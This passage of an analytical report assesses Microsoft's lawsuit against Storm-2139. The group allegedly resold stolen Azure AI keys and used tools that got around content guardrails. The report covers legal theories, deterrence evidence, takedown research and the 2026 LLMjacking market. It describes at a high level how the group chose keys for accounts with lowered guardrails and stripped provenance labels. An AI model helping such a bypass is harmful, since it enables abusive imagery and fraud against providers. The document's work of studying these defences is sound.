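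Microsoft's argument about the stolen keys is also open to dispute, because courts disagree on whether using another person's valid password is circumvention. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004), a New York federal court held that it was not, because the intruder had used the access control as designed. A California court took the opposite view in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010). This disagreement may be why Microsoft does not rest its claim on the stolen keys alone, and also describes the requests as "dynamically manipulated" and "maliciously configured".

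A newer objection, based on standing, is less of a threat. In *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims*, Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026) argue that a plaintiff who complains only of unauthorized access may lack standing, the concrete injury a federal court requires. They draw on a case in which a judge dismissed a news publisher's DMCA claim against OpenAI because the publisher had shown no actual harm. Microsoft should have standing because it alleges unpaid use of its service and months of repair costs.

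### What an unopposed case can settle

Microsoft can win a permanent injunction even if nobody answers the suit. In April 2021, the same federal court in Virginia granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction in a case filed in 2019, after no one had objected (U.S. District Court, 2021).

A default does not oblige the judge to accept every legal theory. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, about the Necurs network of infected computers, a New York federal judge made the injunction permanent but granted Microsoft's request on only five of its claims. The Virginia judge could also accept only some claims, for instance by ruling for Microsoft on computer fraud without addressing the filters. The early orders reveal little about his view of the filters, because one strong claim can justify an injunction. A ruling for Microsoft on the filters would also carry limited weight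 with other judges if nobody had argued against it.

In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), a U.S. District Court judge found that the operators of a network of hijacked devices would probably not comply with a judgment for damages, and counted this as a reason to grant an injunction. The $12.5 million that Microsoft could receive under the DMCA is likely to be just as hard to collect.

A default is not always final. In a Google case against two alleged botnet operators, the defendants appeared after the clerk had entered a default and argued that Google had not served them properly and that the court had no jurisdiction. The judge set the default aside, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators*. She later entered judgment against them after they failed to cooperate with discovery.

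Serving the defendants could raise the same dispute here, because the amended complaint places them in eight countries and territories outside the United States. In the Amadey-StealC case, the court let Microsoft serve the unnamed defendants electronically, partly through a public web page. *'Baby Shark' Ruling Doesn't Stop Google Anti-Phishing Fight* (Brush, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Manhattan judge also accepted electronic service on defendants in China, despite an appellate ruling that had required service by mail. Judges in Virginia do not have to follow either decision.

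## Whether the lawsuit deterred AI misuse

Microsoft will probably never collect damages in this case, so much of the suit's value depends on whether it stops people from misusing AI. Masada thinks it can. In January 2025, he wrote that Microsoft keeps strengthening its services, but that criminals "relentlessly innovate" and get past even robust protections. A company that only improves its filters will always be reacting to methods criminals have already used. He therefore wants Microsoft to pursue the offenders too, by seizing the websites they depend on, naming them publicly, referring them to the police and pressing for new criminal laws.

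In his February Microsoft post, Masada says the suit is meant to "deter others intent on weaponizing our AI technology". He later says that such action can have a powerful deterrent effect on a network's own members, and all his evidence is about them. Microsoft also uses the word "deter" loosely. It writes on its Digital Crimes Unit page that disrupting criminals' infrastructure can deter cybercrime, but someone who has lost a website may be as willing as ever to break the law.

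Microsoft still had technical options against Storm-2139, even if determined offenders may eventually get past any guardrail. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *A Peek Inside Microsoft’s Global Fight Against Cyber Threats* (2025), Masada called the contest over guardrails "a little bit of cat and mouse". He also said, more explicitly than in his posts, that the group's tools picked out stolen keys for accounts where the customer had lowered the guardrails or the thief could lower them. In those accounts, the group did not need to defeat Microsoft's best protections. Microsoft decides which customers may change those settings and whether a key alone is enough to log in.

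### The laws Microsoft wants

Masada refers readers to Microsoft's 2024 policy report, *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, for the legal part of his argument. In the foreword, Microsoft president Brad Smith asks Congress for a "deepfake fraud statute" that would let prosecutors and state attorneys general pursue AI-generated scams directly. Microsoft suggests modelling it on a 2010 law against faking caller ID. Smith also wants Congress to make AI companies label synthetic content with provenance data, and wants federal and state laws on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to cover AI-generated pictures.

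The report also makes many smaller proposals. Microsoft wants longer sentences for fraudsters who use synthetic content, and a ban on deceptively stripping provenance labels from files, something the Storm-2139 software could allegedly do. It asks Congress to make clear that companies may test whether their own models can produce child abuse images, because current law gives no clear basis for such tests. It also wants public money for education campaigns and for groups that help victims.

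The proposal on intimate images fits the Storm-2139 case best. Federal law had let victims sue over the sharing of such images since 2022, but Microsoft noted that no federal criminal law specifically covered it. This helps explain why Microsoft sued over its computers, software and trademarks, even though the sexual images made the case newsworthy. Congress partly closed the gap in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The act does not cover someone who makes such an image but does not publish it.

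Creating new criminal offences makes prosecution easier only where the police can reach the suspect. The difficulty of reaching the people Microsoft has named may be a bigger obstacle to prosecuting them than any gap in the law.

### How the network reacted

Masada's main evidence of deterrence is how people reacted on the group's chat channels, which Microsoft was monitoring, after the court unsealed the file on 10 January 2025. They speculated about who the John Does were and what might happen to them. Somebody posted what they said was one member's real name. Others doxed Microsoft's lawyers, publishing their names, personal details and in some cases photographs. The lawyers then received emails, several apparently from members of the group who blamed other members. At least one email arrived the day after the unsealing.

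The members' accusations against one another helped the investigators, who can look for an accused alias in other records, such as data from the seized website or documents obtained through the court. Maurice Mason of the DCU said in the Microsoft feature of May 2025 that members began informing on one another as the pressure grew. *Microsoft Outs Hackers Behind Tools to Bypass Generative AI Guardrails* (Bass, 2025) reported that Microsoft had identified some members by watching them blame each other.

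Besides tips, the unit had other sources. Masada told the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that sinkhole data and civil discovery had helped it identify about a dozen main actors. Microsoft then used its "discretion" to name the four developers it thought most prolific and culpable. Naming them set off more chatter, which Microsoft says gave it more evidence. By June 2025 the company had also sent referrals to the FBI, Europol and other agencies.

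The suit seems to have worked as a way of finding people, but it is much less clear that it deterred them. Someone frightened by a lawsuit may give up, or may pick a new alias and move to a private channel, and outsiders can't tell which happened. The doxing of Microsoft's lawyers is even harder to interpret as fear, because it was retaliation, and it could make other companies' lawyers hesitate to bring a similar case.

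Microsoft also chose which messages to publish. Its post shows a handful of screenshots, and messages from members who dismissed the suit would not have helped show that it had an effect. Some of the messages came from anonymous users, who may have been amused onlookers. CyberScoop and Bass both described panic in the group, but they relied on Microsoft's account.

The timing also makes deterrence hard to judge. Microsoft had already cancelled the stolen keys when it sued, so any drop in abuse at that point came from the cancellation. The best evidence of deterrence would be a monthly count of requests made to Azure with stolen keys before and after January 2025. Microsoft is better placed than anyone to produce this count, but it has published no such figures for Storm-2139.

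### Results of Microsoft's other cases

Microsoft did publish a measurement for Storm-1152, the Vietnamese group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* says that sign-up traffic fell by about 60% immediately after the company seized the group's websites in December 2023. Masada describes a larger drop, from 30 million fake accounts a month at the group's peak to almost none.

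The two figures are compatible. The 60% refers to all sign-ups, including those of ordinary customers, and Microsoft had judged at least 60% of sign-ups to be abusive. If the sign-ups that disappeared were abusive, the seizure removed nearly all abusive sign-ups.

But the group came back with a new site, RockCAPTCHA, which sold ways around the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human. The group also made new instructional videos for its customers. Microsoft filed a second suit the following July to take over the site. Arkose Labs, a security company that worked on the case, found that the group was using AI to imitate human behaviour and trying to recruit AI engineers, including professors.

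Masada says the group and one of its main competitors eventually announced that they would stop selling Microsoft accounts because Microsoft was so aggressive. He called this a case where "disruption led to deterrence". It is the best evidence he offers, because the sellers changed what they did based on what they expected Microsoft to do next.

It may have done little for other companies, though. The sellers withdrew their Microsoft product, but Masada says the group had also been creating fake accounts at Google and Yahoo, and he does not say that this stopped. The same could happen with stolen AI access. Some of the Storm-2139 proxies allegedly reached several companies' models, so a seller who is afraid of Microsoft could stop selling Azure access and keep selling access to the others.

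Several of the unit's later cases led to arrests or did lasting damage to a service.

| Target | What was seized | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake ONNX | 240 domains, November 2024 | Prison sentences of two to three years in Egypt, February 2026 |
| Storm-2139 | A website, by January 2025 | Four people named, no reported arrests |
| RaccoonO365 | 338 domains, September 2025 | Arrests in Nigeria, December 2025 |
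| RedVDS | Marketplaces and customer portals, January 2026 | Over 95% of its infrastructure gone by March 2026 |
| EvilTokens | 50 websites, September 2026 | Two men arrested in the UK |

The Egyptian sentences in Microsoft's list of operations came fifteen months after the seizure, so the lack of news about Storm-2139 in the first year meant little, but almost two years have now passed. Arrests also depend heavily on the local police. One of the four people Microsoft named appears to live in the United Kingdom, where Woollacott reported the EvilTokens arrests. Iran seems unlikely to arrest someone at Microsoft's request.

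Even the successful cases did not keep newcomers away. EvilTokens appeared in February 2026, the month of the Egyptian sentences, and hit thousands of organisations within six months. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that after the company acted against Fox Tempest, its operators tried to move their customers to a similar service.

In Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026), Masada acknowledges that attackers who lose a popular tool often shift to alternatives such as the phishing service Tycoon 2FA. He counts this as progress, arguing that sustained pressure stops any one service from staying dominant. Yet by mid-2025 Tycoon 2FA was itself fairly dominant, accounting for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked.

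He gives better evidence in the same post. Some operators shut down or moved to closed channels to avoid legal action, and Tycoon 2FA's operator refused to sell to Microsoft's investigators without a trusted intermediary. They were plainly worried about being caught. Their caution probably loses them customers, but it makes the next investigation harder.

Longer campaigns seem to work better. In 2023 Microsoft and the software company Fortra went to court over pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing a network's defences that had become popular with criminals. They kept looking for new copies afterwards. Two years later Masada, speaking from memory, said the number of affected devices had fallen by almost 90%. The Storm-2139 suit went after one threat and seized a single website. In June 2026 Masada wrote in a Microsoft post that it was "no longer enough to go after threats one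 by one".

### Research on takedowns

Independent researchers have measured how takedowns affect booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. Like the sellers of stolen AI access, booters charge small sums to customers with little technical skill. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police actions. Takedowns of single booters preceded significant but short-lived drops in attacks. A larger FBI operation in December 2018, which combined seizures with arrests, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

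*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) examines an even bigger international operation against booters, which began in December 2022. More than half of the booters seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, although the new sites had 80 to 90% fewer visitors. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures achieved little. Some operators did leave the business.

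If the market for AI access behaves like the booter market, seizing one website would have reduced misuse for a few weeks. The effect might have been shorter, because booters need a public site that customers can find, while Storm-2139's members also met on message boards and chat servers that were not seized. The finding about court cases is more worrying for Masada, because naming four people abroad mostly generates publicity until someone arrests them.

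### LLMjacking in 2026

The trade in stolen AI access was thriving almost two years after Microsoft sued. The Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, described it in *The Rise of LLMJacking* in November 2026, based on their investigations of attacks on companies that used a range of cloud and AI providers. The victims included banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. Some incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, over twice Sysdig's 2024 worst-case estimate of about $46,000 a day.

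The sellers have also become more organised. Google's researchers describe "LLM mixers", underground services that pool stolen keys and cloud credentials and resell the model access they provide. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports that one mixer offered unlimited use for around $60 a month, when a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. The researchers linked that mixer to someone who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

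Unlimited access sells for $60, which suggests that sellers have plenty of stolen keys and are not very worried about lawsuits. If lawsuits had made this business much riskier, sellers would presumably charge more.

Microsoft's researchers have seen thieves go after the keys stored in LiteLLM gateways, the software some companies use to route requests to different AI models (Gund and Maniath, 2026, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*). A gateway often holds keys for several providers, so one break-in can yield more than a search through public code.

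It is harder to say how common LLMjacking is. Mandiant sees the victims who ask for help, and companies that sell security have a reason to stress the danger. Yet Allan Juma, an engineer at the security firm ESET, told Tredger that the practice is still niche and that there is little data on it from South Africa, though he added that large banks and telecoms companies there had become primary targets. Much more AI is in use than in 2024, so theft would probably have grown whatever Microsoft did. Without the lawsuit it might have grown faster, or more of it might have hit Azure. These figures don't show whether the suit had either effect, but they do rule out that it deterred most would-be thieves.

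### Reception and similar lawsuits

Three days after the court unsealed the file, the security writer Bruce Schneier gave the lawsuit lukewarm support in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI "Hacking as a Service" Scheme*, writing, "Not sure this will matter in the end, but it's a positive move" (Schneier, 2025). Some of his readers were harsher. One called a suit against ten John Does "lawsuit as performance art", and another asked whether Microsoft was covering up its own mistakes. The first criticism became weaker in February, when Microsoft named four of the defendants. The second still has some merit, because Microsoft let people access an account with only a key.

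In his February post, Masada partly answers doubts like Schneier's by writing that "no disruption is complete in one day" and that the work takes persistence. That is reasonable, but it makes his argument compatible with almost any result, because he could take a fall in abuse as evidence that the suit worked and continued abuse as evidence that Microsoft needs to bring more suits.

A more basic objection to leaving this work to a company is that it does not answer to the public as prosecutors do. Jason Lyons, an investigator in the unit, described its choice of cases as a kind of triage, which weighs the impact against the resources required and considers whether Microsoft is willing to name people publicly. Prosecutors also ration their time, but they have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt before anyone is punished. Microsoft published four names and a diagram of the alleged network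 when no court had heard from any of the people in it.

Masada would presumably reply that a judge has to approve each seizure and that his unit passes its evidence to the police. He told the podcast that Microsoft lets his team "test the limits" of the law because a court can always say no. But a judge is less likely to refuse a request after hearing only from Microsoft's lawyers.

Microsoft called this its first legal case to stop people from creating harmful AI content. Masada says other companies sue too, but mostly over abuse of their marketplaces or brands. Two suits by other AI developers fit that description, and neither was about stolen access to a model. In November 2023, Google sued people who had advertised fake downloads of Bard, its chatbot at the time, to spread malware. In June 2025, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, an app for making fake nude pictures of people,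 to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram.
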